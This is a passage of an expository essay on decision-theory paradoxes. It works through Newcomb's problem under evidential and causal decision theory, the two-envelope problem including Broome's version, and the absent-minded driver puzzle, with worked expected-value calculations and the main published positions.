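# Engineering and philosophical answers to decision-theory paradoxes

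## The dispute and the terms it uses

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. A paradox in decision theory is a choice for which two apparently sound arguments lead to opposite acts. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take one box or two. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Philosophers have argued ever since about which choice is right.

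People respond to such cases in two ways. An engineer would ask who knows what, in what order things happen, and how the predictor works. On this view, a paradox is a sign of a bad description, and competent people will all compute the same answer once they have the missing facts. Many philosophers hold that two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what it is rational to do. The two responses may not work equally well on every paradox, so it helps to have a way to tell, for each one, whether more facts would end the disagreement.

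### Acts, states and expected value

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, the possible states of the world, and the value of each act in each state. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a small example, a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Her acts are studying and not studying. The states, as she sets them out, are that she passes and that she fails. The outcomes are the four combinations, and she values them like this:

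| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

A student reasons that she should not study because not studying is better whether she passes or fails. She is relying on dominance, the principle that one should choose the act that is better in every state. Her mistake is to apply it when her act affects which state occurs. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

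Dominance therefore requires that the states be independent of the acts, and "independent" has three senses. An act and a state are logically independent if every combination of the two is possible. They are probabilistically independent if learning that the agent did the act would not change the probability of the state, and causally independent if the act has no influence on the state. In the exam case, probabilistic and causal independence both fail, so the case is uncontroversial. Disagreement arises when an act is evidence about a state that it cannot influence.

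Decision theorists have two main formulas, and they differ over exactly those cases. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by

EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a state, and u(a, s) is the value of doing *a* when *s* holds. Σ means adding up the products for all the states, which must cover every possibility without overlapping. P(s | a), the probability of *s* conditional on *a*, is how likely the agent thinks *s* is, supposing she in fact does *a*, with her own act counted as evidence like any other.

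Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by

CV(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where the states must now be ones that the act cannot influence. P(s) is the agent's probability for *s*, and it stays the same whichever act she is considering.

This second formula does not fit the exam, because studying influences passing. For such cases, causal decision theorists use a more general version, with P(s // a) in place of P(s). The double stroke marks a different kind of supposition, namely how likely *s* would be if the agent were to do *a*. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a historical example. If Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, then, since we know that it never used them, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented it. If Germany had had them, Hitler would probably have used them. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT the second.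 For the student, both give the same numbers, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps her pass, so a follower of either theory studies.

### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing, and she keeps whatever is inside. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. If it expected her to take both boxes or to choose at random, such as by tossing a coin, it left the opaque box empty. Her choice does not change the contents.

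She knows all of this and wants only to get as much money as possible. In Nozick's description, the predictor has never, to her knowledge, been wrong about her choices, and it has often been right about other people in the same situation, so she believes its prediction will "almost certainly" be correct.

| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
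| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box rests on expected value. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates it for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Nor does the argument depend on a near-perfect predictor. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, the same whether the player takes one box or two. By the EDT formula, in dollars:

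EV(one box) = 1,000,000p

EV(both boxes) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking one box is better when 1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, that is, when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. An EDT agent therefore takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is far less accuracy than the predictor in the story has. The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. In general, it equals one half plus half the ratio of the visible sum to the hidden sum, so with $500,000 in the transparent box it would rise to 75%.

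The argument for taking both boxes is dominance. The player chooses after the prediction, so the choice cannot causally affect the contents, and in each column of the table the player who takes both is $1,000 better off. The CDT formula gives the same result. If *q* is the player's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 for any *q*, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

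A second argument for taking both boxes, which Nozick already noted, uses an imaginary friend. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the friend helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice is better for the player. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether or not the million is in the opaque box. The player knows this before she sees the signal, so she may as well take both boxes even without a friend to advise her.

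One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box got a million, while nearly everyone who took both got a thousand. Two-boxers accept this but say, as *Timeless Decision Theory* reports their view, that the predictor has chosen to reward people for being irrational. To illustrate, suppose there are two buttons marked "blonde" and "dark", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark-haired. Most people who press "blonde" leave rich, but it does not follow that a dark-haired person should have pressed it, because that person could never have won the million.

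EDT also has an awkward consequence that one-boxers have to accept or explain away. Suppose the predictor offers to reveal the contents before the player chooses. An EDT agent who looked would take both boxes whether she saw the million or an empty box, because her act would no longer be evidence about what is inside. Knowing this about herself, she expects a predictor who foresaw the peek to have left the box empty. So she would pay not to look, even though free information about one's own prize does not usually seem worth paying to avoid. The philosopher Brian Skyrms made this point in 1982.

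The parties still agree on the table, on the timing, and that the million is much more likely given that the player takes one box. They even agree that one-boxing would be good news. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, calls an act's value as news its "auspiciousness" and its value as a means of bringing about outcomes its "efficacy". *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports his view that people feel torn in Newcomb's problem because auspiciousness favors one-boxing while efficacy favors two-boxing. He thinks efficacy should decide how to act. An evidential decision theorist thinks there is only one quantity to weigh, because choosing the best act is the same as choosing the best news when you are the one who makes the news.

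According to Slate, Nozick put the problem to many friends and students, and almost all of them found the answer obvious. But he reported that they split nearly in half over which answer was right, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly".

Professional philosophers have not converged either. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, last surveyed the profession in the autumn of 2020. Its *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 people who answered the question, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% toward one box, and 30.81% gave some other response. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Another 714 people, 40% of the sample, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Specialists favour two boxes more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*,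 an online breakdown of the same data, has 73% of the decision theorists for two boxes and 21% for one. There were only 48 decision theorists, so the 21% amounts to about ten people, but they are unlikely to have overlooked that the contents of the boxes were already fixed.

The 30.81% that PhilPapers counts as "other" covers answers such as that the question is too unclear to answer and that there is no fact of the matter. A respondent who chooses "too unclear" sides with the engineer.

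### What to build and what to do

Suppose the player hears about the game on Monday, the predictor studies her on Tuesday, and she faces the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday she can still influence the prediction. If she can bind herself to take one box, by a contract with a ruinous penalty or a pill that alters her character, she will very probably cause the predictor to put the million in. Precommitment is binding oneself in advance so that the alternative is no longer open, and on Monday a causal decision theorist favors it as much as anyone. If she has not bound herself by Wednesday, the same theorist takes both boxes without having changed her mind, because her act can no longer influence the prediction.

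These are answers to two different questions. The engineering question is which decision procedure to build into an agent, or to adopt oneself, given that the agent will face such cases. The act question is which act is rational for an agent who is already in the situation. A programmer who designs a player before the predictor inspects it and the woman on Monday are both asking the engineering question. Joyce imagines an exchange in which a causal decision theorist separates the two questions in reply to a one-boxer. She admits that it would have been better for her to be the one-boxing type, but says that this gives her no reason to take one box now.

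Some theorists do not accept that the answers can differ. Functional decision theorists say the agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, so they take one box on Wednesday too. Defenders of updateless choice say she should keep to the policy, the plan for every situation she might meet, that looked best before she learned which situation she was in. Both camps have to argue, not assume, that what makes a procedure good to build also makes its output rational on the day. A two-boxer, in turn, cannot dismiss the engineering question as changing the subject, since anyone who designs an agent needs an answer to it.

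### Five diagnoses and a test

When two plausible arguments lead to opposite acts, something has gone wrong, but the problem can differ from case to case. There are at least five possibilities.

1. A word or symbol has two meanings, and the argument needs both. "Independent" could do this in a careless statement of dominance, where a reader nods at the causal sense and then applies the principle in the probabilistic one.
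2. The description leaves out a fact, and each side has filled the gap in its own way. If one reader pictures a predictor who studied the player's past and another pictures one who can somehow see the future, they are playing different games.
3. The stipulations cannot all hold. Take a predictor who announces each forecast to a player who always does the opposite of what she hears, and add that the predictor is never wrong. No such game exists, and there is no right way to play it.
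4. People have taken two questions for one. One party says what sort of agent it pays to be, the other says what to do now, and each thinks the other has answered wrongly.
5. The parties disagree about rationality itself. They have the same facts and the same question, and they still rank the acts differently.

Under any of the first four, clearing up the confusion should dissolve the paradox, which means showing that the rival answers respond to different problems or different questions, or that nobody had asked a coherent question. Under the fifth, it will not dissolve the paradox, though it may show more exactly what the disagreement is about.

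Some evidence suggests that missing facts matter in Newcomb's problem, at least for people new to it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments in which a game-show host offers the player $1,000, and a machine has already paid $1 million into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. In the first experiment, 84.8% of 99 participants refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box. In the second, 66.3% of 92 participants took the $1,000. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine gathers its information before the player arrives. It also used a different recruitment platform and had four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to think about the outcomes in which the machine is wrong.

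Because three things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. The researchers suspect that the extra questions did more than the extra sentence, since the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had used similar wording in 1992 and still found 65% of 40 people taking one box. The researchers also excluded about seven in ten participants, which mostly reflects how hard the task is to follow. Still, such a large swing suggests that many casual one-boxers imagine a game in which their choice affects the money. That misreading does not explain the 33.7% who turned down the $1,000 even in the second experiment, or the decision theorists who take one box.

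The test for any paradox is to write out each of its complete versions and check whether it has an agreed answer. A version is complete when neither side can name a further fact that would change its verdict. An answer is agreed when followers of the rival theories, each reasoning correctly by their own theory, choose the same act, so people's slips in reasoning don't count as disagreement. Specification (adding the facts that a description leaves out) dissolves the paradox if and only if every complete version has an agreed answer.

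In two easy versions of Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential decision theorists agree. In the first, the predictor always puts the million in and then removes it through a trapdoor if the player reaches for the transparent box. Her act now causes the loss, so even a causal decision theorist takes one box. In the second, the predictor forecasts by tossing a coin, and its good record is luck. Its chance of being right about the next player is 50%, just under the 50.05% threshold for taking one box, so even an evidential decision theorist who knows this takes both. If one person had the first game in mind and another had the second, they could argue for years over a disagreement that one sentence specifying the game would settle. Nozick meant the hard version, in which the prediction has already been made, there is no trapdoor, and luck does not explain the predictor's record. In that version,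 EDT and CDT give opposite answers on the same facts. It is still open whether that version is completely specified and whether it is coherent.

If disagreement survives in a complete version, the test shows only that no further fact about the boxes will resolve it. One side may still have a false theory of rationality, so it does not follow that both sides are right or that neither is.

Another complaint is that the cases are unrealistic. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, Jack Spencer calls the familiar story "fantastical", but adds that realistic problems with the same structure might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Some critics argue that a decision theory is for the situations agents normally meet, and that nobody should tune it to give the right answer in abnormal ones. These critics can accept that a case is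 coherent, and even that it has a correct answer, but deny that failing to give that answer counts against the theory.

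## Two envelopes and the absent-minded driver

Some puzzles do disappear once all the facts are specified. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat. If the player then switches to the remaining door, they win the car two times in three, though many people refuse to believe it. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, compare this with a game in which the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens a door with a goat behind it. In that game, switching wins only half the time. People who insist that switching makes no difference may be picturing this second game. Di Lavore and colleagues conclude, as an engineer would, that "proper formalisation dispels confusion".

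The two envelopes problem is a harder test of that claim.

### One letter for two amounts

Two identical envelopes contain money, one twice as much as the other. A player picks one at random and, before opening it, may swap it for the other. It seems obvious that swapping is pointless, since she knows nothing about one envelope that she does not know about the other. But she could reason as follows. Call the amount in her envelope A. The other envelope is equally likely to contain 2A or A/2, so its expected value is

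½ × 2A + ½ × A/2 = 5A/4

The expected value of the other envelope is 25% more than what she has, so she should swap. The same reasoning then gives her a reason to swap back, and she could go on forever.

The mistake is that A stands for a different amount in each half of the sum. Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. The other envelope contains 2A only if she is holding the $10, and it contains A/2 only if she is holding the $20. So 2A is $20, A/2 is $10, and the other envelope is worth ½ × $20 + ½ × $10 = $15 on average. Her own envelope is also worth $15 on average. If she swaps, she is equally likely to gain or lose $10. To get 5A/4 with A fixed, she would have to think that the other envelope might contain $5 if A is $10, or $40 if A is $20, but the envelopes contain only $10 and $20.

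5A/4 is the right answer in a different game. Suppose the organiser puts $10 in the player's envelope, then tosses a coin to decide whether to put $20 or $5 in the other. The other envelope is worth $12.50 on average, so the player should swap. The economist Barry Nalebuff described a game of this kind in 1988. People who find the argument for swapping convincing may be imagining this game. Once the organiser explains how she filled the envelopes, there is nothing left to dispute. Evidential and causal decision theorists also agree, because the player's choice neither affects what is in the envelopes nor is evidence about it.

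Opening the envelope partly repairs the argument for swapping, because the amount the player finds, *a*, is a single number. The probability that the other envelope contains 2*a* then depends on which pairs of amounts she thought likely beforehand. Say there are ten equally likely pairs, ($1, $2), ($2, $4) and so on up to ($512, $1,024). If she finds $1, she gains $1 by swapping. If she finds anything from $2 to $512, the other envelope is equally likely to contain double or half that amount, so she gains 25% on average by swapping. If she finds $1,024, she loses $512 by swapping. This happens only one time in twenty, but the average loss of $25.60 per game exactly cancels the average gain from all the other cases.

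The 25% gain can hold for every amount she might find only if there is no largest amount and each pair is as likely as the next larger one. But no probability distribution can give the same positive probability to infinitely many pairs, so this version of the argument relies on incoherent beliefs.

### Broome's version

The philosopher John Broome, in *The Two-envelope Paradox* (1995), used a distribution that avoids this objection. The pair is ($2ⁿ, $2ⁿ⁺¹) with probability (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The pair ($1, $2) therefore has probability 1/3, ($2, $4) has 2/9, and ($4, $8) has 4/27. The probabilities of all the pairs add up to 1. The player again gets one envelope of the pair at random.

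If she finds $1, the other envelope must contain $2, so she swaps. Suppose she finds a larger amount, *a*. She has either the larger half of one pair or the smaller half of the next pair up, which is only two thirds as likely. The odds are therefore 3 to 2 that she has the larger amount. The other envelope contains *a*/2 with probability 3/5 and 2*a* with probability 2/5, so it is worth

3/5 × a/2 + 2/5 × 2a = 1.1a

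She gains 10% on average by swapping, whatever amount above $1 she finds. Here *a* means the same thing throughout, and the distribution is proper.

The envelopes are still symmetrical, so she has no reason to swap without looking, even though she would want to swap whatever amount she saw. This conflict arises because the prizes have infinite expected value. The expected value of the smaller amount is the sum of 2ⁿ × (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, or (1/3)(4/3)ⁿ, over all n. Each term is larger than the one before, so the sum is infinite. The expected value of either unopened envelope is infinite too, and the expected gain from swapping is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

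The paradox arises because the expected gain from switching depends on how the possibilities are grouped. If the player groups them by pair, she is as likely to gain the difference as to lose it, so each pair contributes zero and the total is zero. If she groups them by the amount she finds, every amount contributes a gain. Finding $1 contributes 1/6 of a dollar, finding $2 contributes 1/18, and the running total grows without limit as she includes larger amounts. Grouping doesn't matter when either the gains or the losses have a finite total. Here both totals are infinite, so regrouping can change the answer.

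This explains why the usual step from "I would swap whatever I saw" to "I should swap now" fails, but a puzzle remains. Suppose two players open one envelope each, and both correctly expect to gain at least 10% by trading. Neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade, because each would have been willing whatever was in the envelope. To maximize expected value, both should trade, even though one will lose exactly what the other gains.

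The philosopher David Chalmers attributes the paradox to the odd behaviour of infinity, and thinks that decision theory generally fails for gambles whose expected value is not finite. Michael Clark and Nicholas Shackel reply that this leaves too much unexplained, since we can sometimes see which of two such gambles is better. Adding a dollar to every prize of a gamble with infinite expected value, for instance, clearly improves it. They want a decision theory that can handle these cases. Others point out that no organiser has unlimited money, or assume a limit on how much money can be worth to a player. With either limit, swapping is a bad idea above some amount.

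Limiting the organiser's money changes the game, so it does not answer the question about Broome's game. Broome already specifies the probability of every pair and how the player gets her envelope. The player still lacks a rule for ranking acts whose expected gain is undefined, and she cannot derive one from further facts about the envelopes.

### The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver puzzle, which involves no infinite sums, comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). A man in a bar late at night is planning his drive home along the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both exits, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember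 whether he has already passed another.

Suppose first that he has to decide in the bar either to exit or to drive on. He will do the same thing at both exits, so he cannot get home, and driving on is the better plan because the motel is worth more than the 0 he gets at the first exit. But suppose he sets out with this plan and comes to an exit. The plan takes him past both exits, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Turning off is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets at the motel. So he wants to abandon his plan, even though he always knew he would come to an exit and his preferences have not changed. But if he decides that he is the kind of driver who turns off, he must be at the first exit, since he would never have got past it, and so he should drive on.

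He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. More generally, let *p* be the probability that he drives on at an exit. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so a trip is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. His best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

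Now he comes to an exit. How likely is it to be the first? Every trip includes the first exit, and two thirds of trips include the second, so over many trips he would visit them in the ratio 3 to 2. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a credence, or degree of belief, of 3/5 that he is at the first exit. Suppose he reconsiders *p* for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. With credence α that he is at the first, the expected value is

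α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α = 1, p is 2/3, the same as in the plan, but with α = 3/5 it is 1.2/3.6 = 1/3. By this calculation, driving on with probability 1/3 is worth 1.8, while keeping to the plan is worth 1.6. At the wheel, he seems to have a good reason to turn off twice as often as he planned.

If he did so on every trip, he would average only 1, because 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1. His credence of 3/5 would also be wrong, because it assumed that he would drive on two thirds of the time. If he drives on only a third of the time, he should be 75% confident that he is at the first exit, and putting 3/4 into the formula gives 1/2 instead of 1/3. The choice and the credence are consistent only at p = 4/9, so the calculation at the wheel leads to a rule that averages about 1.19 per trip, which is worse than the plan.

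The change in his credence is not by itself a sign of irrationality. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows this with a passenger who has no control over the car. At each of two exits the car turns off with probability ½, and the passenger cannot tell the exits apart. At the start, she thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the car will pass both. At an exit, she thinks the chance is 1/3, although she has learned nothing unexpected. Suppose someone offers her a $30 ticket at the start and at each exit, and each ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. She should refuse the ticket at the start and accept it at an exit. If she buys at every exit, she makes $5 per trip on average, because she holds two tickets on every trip that pays out but only one on two thirds of the trips that don't.

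### Who controls the other exit?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's story contains any paradox. They accept that he should think differently at an exit from how he thought in the bar, but they argue that at an exit he decides only what to do there. He must take what he does at the other exit as given, while recognising that whatever reasoning is right at one exit is right at the other. He therefore looks for a *p* that he would have no reason to depart from at this exit if he used it at the other, rather than for the best *p* for both exits.

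The planned 2/3 passes. His credence that he is at the first exit is 3/5, and he assumes that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other one. If he turns off here, he gets

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

If he drives on and this is the first exit, he will reach the second, where he reaches the motel with probability 2/3 and home with probability 1/3. That is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If this is the second exit, driving on takes him to the motel, worth 1. So driving on is worth

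3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Since the two acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan of driving on two thirds of the time. No other probability makes the acts equally good. If he drives on less often than that at the other exit, he does better to drive on here, and if he drives on more often, he does better to turn off.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already given this calculation in their original paper, where they treat the driver as two selves, each taking the other's choice as fixed. They thank Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape it. But they thought the driver could also reasonably assume that whatever he decides at one exit, he will do again at the next. They found both assumptions intuitive and neither "universally valid".

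Piccione and Rubinstein defended this position in their 1997 reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. Aumann and his colleagues had said that the driver could control the other exit only by some "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what mysterious process assures him that changing his mind now is a one-off and gives no evidence about what he will do when he faces the same situation again. They called the rival assumptions plausible but saw no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. They also said that the puzzle is strongest when the driver has no coin or other randomising device. The repair then gives no recommendation, because he should turn off here if he assumes that he drives on at the other exit, and drive on here if he assumes that he turns off there.

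Part of the repair states the problem better. Nothing in the story lets the driver control, from one exit, what he does at the other. If the calculation that gave 1/3 assumes that he can fix his later choice in advance, it applies to a different problem. The story could be changed to give him that control. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a program that works out the rational odds at each exit, then lets the driver type Y to accept them or N to replace the program with one that uses some other fixed odds from then on.

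Suppose the program gives 2/3 and the replacement gives 1/3. If he assumes he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6. He now really can control a later exit, and he has a reason to reject the program's answer. But a driver who always typed N would see the choice only at the first exit, where N is worth 1 and Y is worth more. So even here he has to decide whether he can treat his present choice as an exception to how he usually chooses.

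That question remains when there is no such program. Aumann and his colleagues have the driver hold the other choice fixed while he considers changing this one. But he knows that he makes both choices with the same evidence and reasoning. Milano and Perea (2023) object on this ground in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They say that if one self arrives at a uniquely rational choice, the other probably will too, so it is natural to think that the two choices would change together.

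Treating the selves as fully separate can also produce outcomes that the driver could never achieve. The economist Itzhak Gilboa modeled the problem as a game between two agents, with chance deciding which of them reaches the first exit. In one stable outcome, both drive on with probability 2/3. In another, one agent always turns off and the other always drives on. They get home half the time, when the one who drives on goes first, so the average payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that no plan can give the driver that much, because he cannot plan to act differently at two exits he cannot tell apart.

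Milano and Perea offer a version of the story in which the conflict disappears. In it, being absent-minded at an exit means driving past without noticing it. Before he leaves, the driver considers whether this will happen at neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. When he notices an exit, he learns that he is not absent-minded at both. This gives him no reason to change his plan, because if he had been absent-minded at both, he would have ended up at the motel whatever he had planned. In the original story, however, the driver notices every exit he comes to but cannot tell which one it is. Milano and Perea say that they have reformulated the problem, so they also address the original story.

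### What the driver's choice tells him

In the original story, causal and evidential decision theory can give different answers. A causal decision theorist treats the driver's choice at the other exit as fixed, because turning at one exit does not cause him to turn at the other. An evidential decision theorist treats his choice of *p* as evidence that he uses the same *p* at the other exit. The choice is also evidence about where he is, because the more often he drives on, the more often he reaches the second exit. Milano and Perea report that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compared the two approaches in 2015 and found that, with a biased coin available, the causal answer was 2/3, while the evidential answer depended on how the driver works out his probabilities.

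If he counts visits to exits, as before, his credence that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + p). Substituting this for α gives an expected value of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Milano and Perea get the same number from a different model, in which the driver is uncertain about both the time and where the trip will end. On seeing an exit, he learns that he has not already turned off onto the wrong road, so they think he faces a different decision from the one he faced in the bar and is not inconsistent in departing from the planned 2/3.

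The four ways of reasoning at an exit, and what each would earn him if he followed it on every trip, are as follows.

| What he assumes at an exit | Probability of driving on | Average value of a trip |
|---|---|---|
| He sets both choices, and his credence stays at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| He sets both choices, and his credence must fit his choice | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| His choice is evidence about the other choice and about where he is | 0.53 | 1.28 |
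| He sets only this choice, and the other stays at 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The last row has the best average, but that doesn't prove its reasoning is right. The averages measure how good each rule is over whole trips, which is what the driver was calculating in the bar. Still, they are evidence of a flaw in the argument for 0.53. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* notes that the calculation behind that figure counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, even though the driver gets only one payoff.

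The driver can avoid the double counting by changing his credence. Suppose he divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches. If he plans to drive on with probability 2/3, one third of his trips end at the first exit and two thirds reach both, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. His probabilities of ending up at home, at the motel or in the disastrous area are now the same as they were in the bar, so an evidential decision theorist who reasons this way keeps to the plan. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that there is no paradox for people who set their credences this way. Philosophers call them "halfers", after their answer to a related puzzle about memory loss.

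But the causal repair does not work with the halfer's credence. If the driver is 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit and again takes his choice at the other exit as fixed, turning off is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, while driving on is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. He would then want to drive on every time. So Aumann and his colleagues need the credence of 3/5 as well as the assumption about control. Betting arguments support that credence. Piccione and Rubinstein show that in a similar problem someone with halfer beliefs would accept a set of bets that loses money on average, and Milano and Perea show that in their model only the credence obtained by counting visits protects the driver from a set of bets that is certain to lose. Someone who accepts these arguments still has to choose between driving on with probability 2/3 and with probability 0.53.

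Dai suggests the simpler method of working out the best plan again at each exit and carrying it out, without asking how likely it is that this is the first exit. This is updateless choice, and it tells the driver to drive on with probability 2/3, or simply to drive on if he has no coin. Piccione and Rubinstein say that commitment to the best plan is obviously the right norm, though they note that some other authors have defended departing from it. They wanted to explain why a driver who works out the value of each act from where he is should reach the same conclusion. The repair explains this only for a driver who already thinks he should hold his other choice fixed, and no further fact about the road or his memory can show that he should.

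## Newcomb's problem as an incompletely described game

The player in Newcomb's problem has to decide whether to treat the prediction as fixed, much as the absent-minded driver had to decide whether to treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that nobody can answer this until the game is described more completely. In their view, one-boxers and two-boxers are each right about a different game. Benford had published papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box, because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

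### Two games

The problem has two variables, the player's choice and the prediction. A joint probability distribution gives the probability of each of their four combinations, such as the predictor expecting one box and the player taking both. One way to work it out is to start with the choice:

P(choice, prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction | choice)

The other way is to start with the prediction:

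P(choice, prediction) = P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction)

Wolpert and Benford represent each formula by a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which other variables each variable's probabilities depend on. They then ask which of these probabilities each party can set.

They call the one-boxer "Fearful". In Fearful's game, the predictor sets its accuracy, P(prediction | choice), and the player sets P(choice). She cannot change the accuracy. If the predictor is perfect, she gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both, so she should take one.

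They call the two-boxer "Realist". In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(prediction), and the player sets P(choice | prediction). Since she doesn't know the prediction, she must choose with the same probabilities whatever it was, which makes her choice statistically independent of it. As in the CDT calculation, she gets $1,000 more on average by taking both boxes, so she should take both.

Each player maximizes expected value in the game they think they are playing. Wolpert and Benford conclude that expected value and dominance do not conflict. Dominance gives the right answer in Realist's game and does not apply in Fearful's.

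### Why she cannot play both

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, and she takes both boxes with probability 75%. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | She takes one box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor expects one box | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| The predictor expects both | 2.5% | 67.5% |

When the predictor expects both boxes, she takes both about 96% of the time. When it expects one, she takes both only 25% of the time. So her choice depends on the prediction, which Realist's game does not allow. If she took both boxes 75% of the time whatever the prediction was, the predictor could not be 90% accurate about each choice.

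Wolpert and Benford prove this more generally. Let α be the predictor's accuracy and *t* the probability that the player takes both boxes. For her choice to be independent of the prediction, the odds that she takes both must be the same after either prediction:

αt / [(1 − α)(1 − t)] = (1 − α)t / [α(1 − t)]

This simplifies to α² = (1 − α)², so α must be ½. If the predictor does better than chance, the only exceptions are players who are certain to take one box or certain to take both.

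*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), a longer version of the paper, tries three ways of merging the games. The first gives each party the powers it has in both games. If the predictor then makes itself perfectly accurate, the player's choice determines the prediction, although in Realist's game the predictor is supposed to set the probability of each prediction independently of the player. The second lets the player set P(choice) and the predictor set P(prediction), which is just Realist's game again. The third lets the player set P(choice | prediction) and the predictor set P(prediction | choice), which leads to the contradiction in the table. The longer version concludes that anyone who states the problem must pick one game or the other, and that each has a single correct answer.

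They call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant because the games are incompatible at any accuracy above one half. The payoffs are irrelevant too, because the proof doesn't use them. Accuracy still affects what Fearful should do, since taking one box is better only when accuracy is above 50.05%.

More surprisingly, they say the order of events does not matter. Neither formula includes a time variable, so the mathematics is the same if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the player has chosen, or even watches her choose. In that version, Fearful worries that the predictor can see what he does, while Realist believes he can hide his choice so well that the predictor can only guess.

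### Facts the story leaves out

The usual story leaves out some facts that matter. Nozick says that the player has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but he gives no figure for its accuracy. Even a figure may not be enough. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) explain in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. Applying EDT requires knowing how often people who take one box were predicted to take one. But the phrase more naturally means that 90% of the people predicted to take one box do so.

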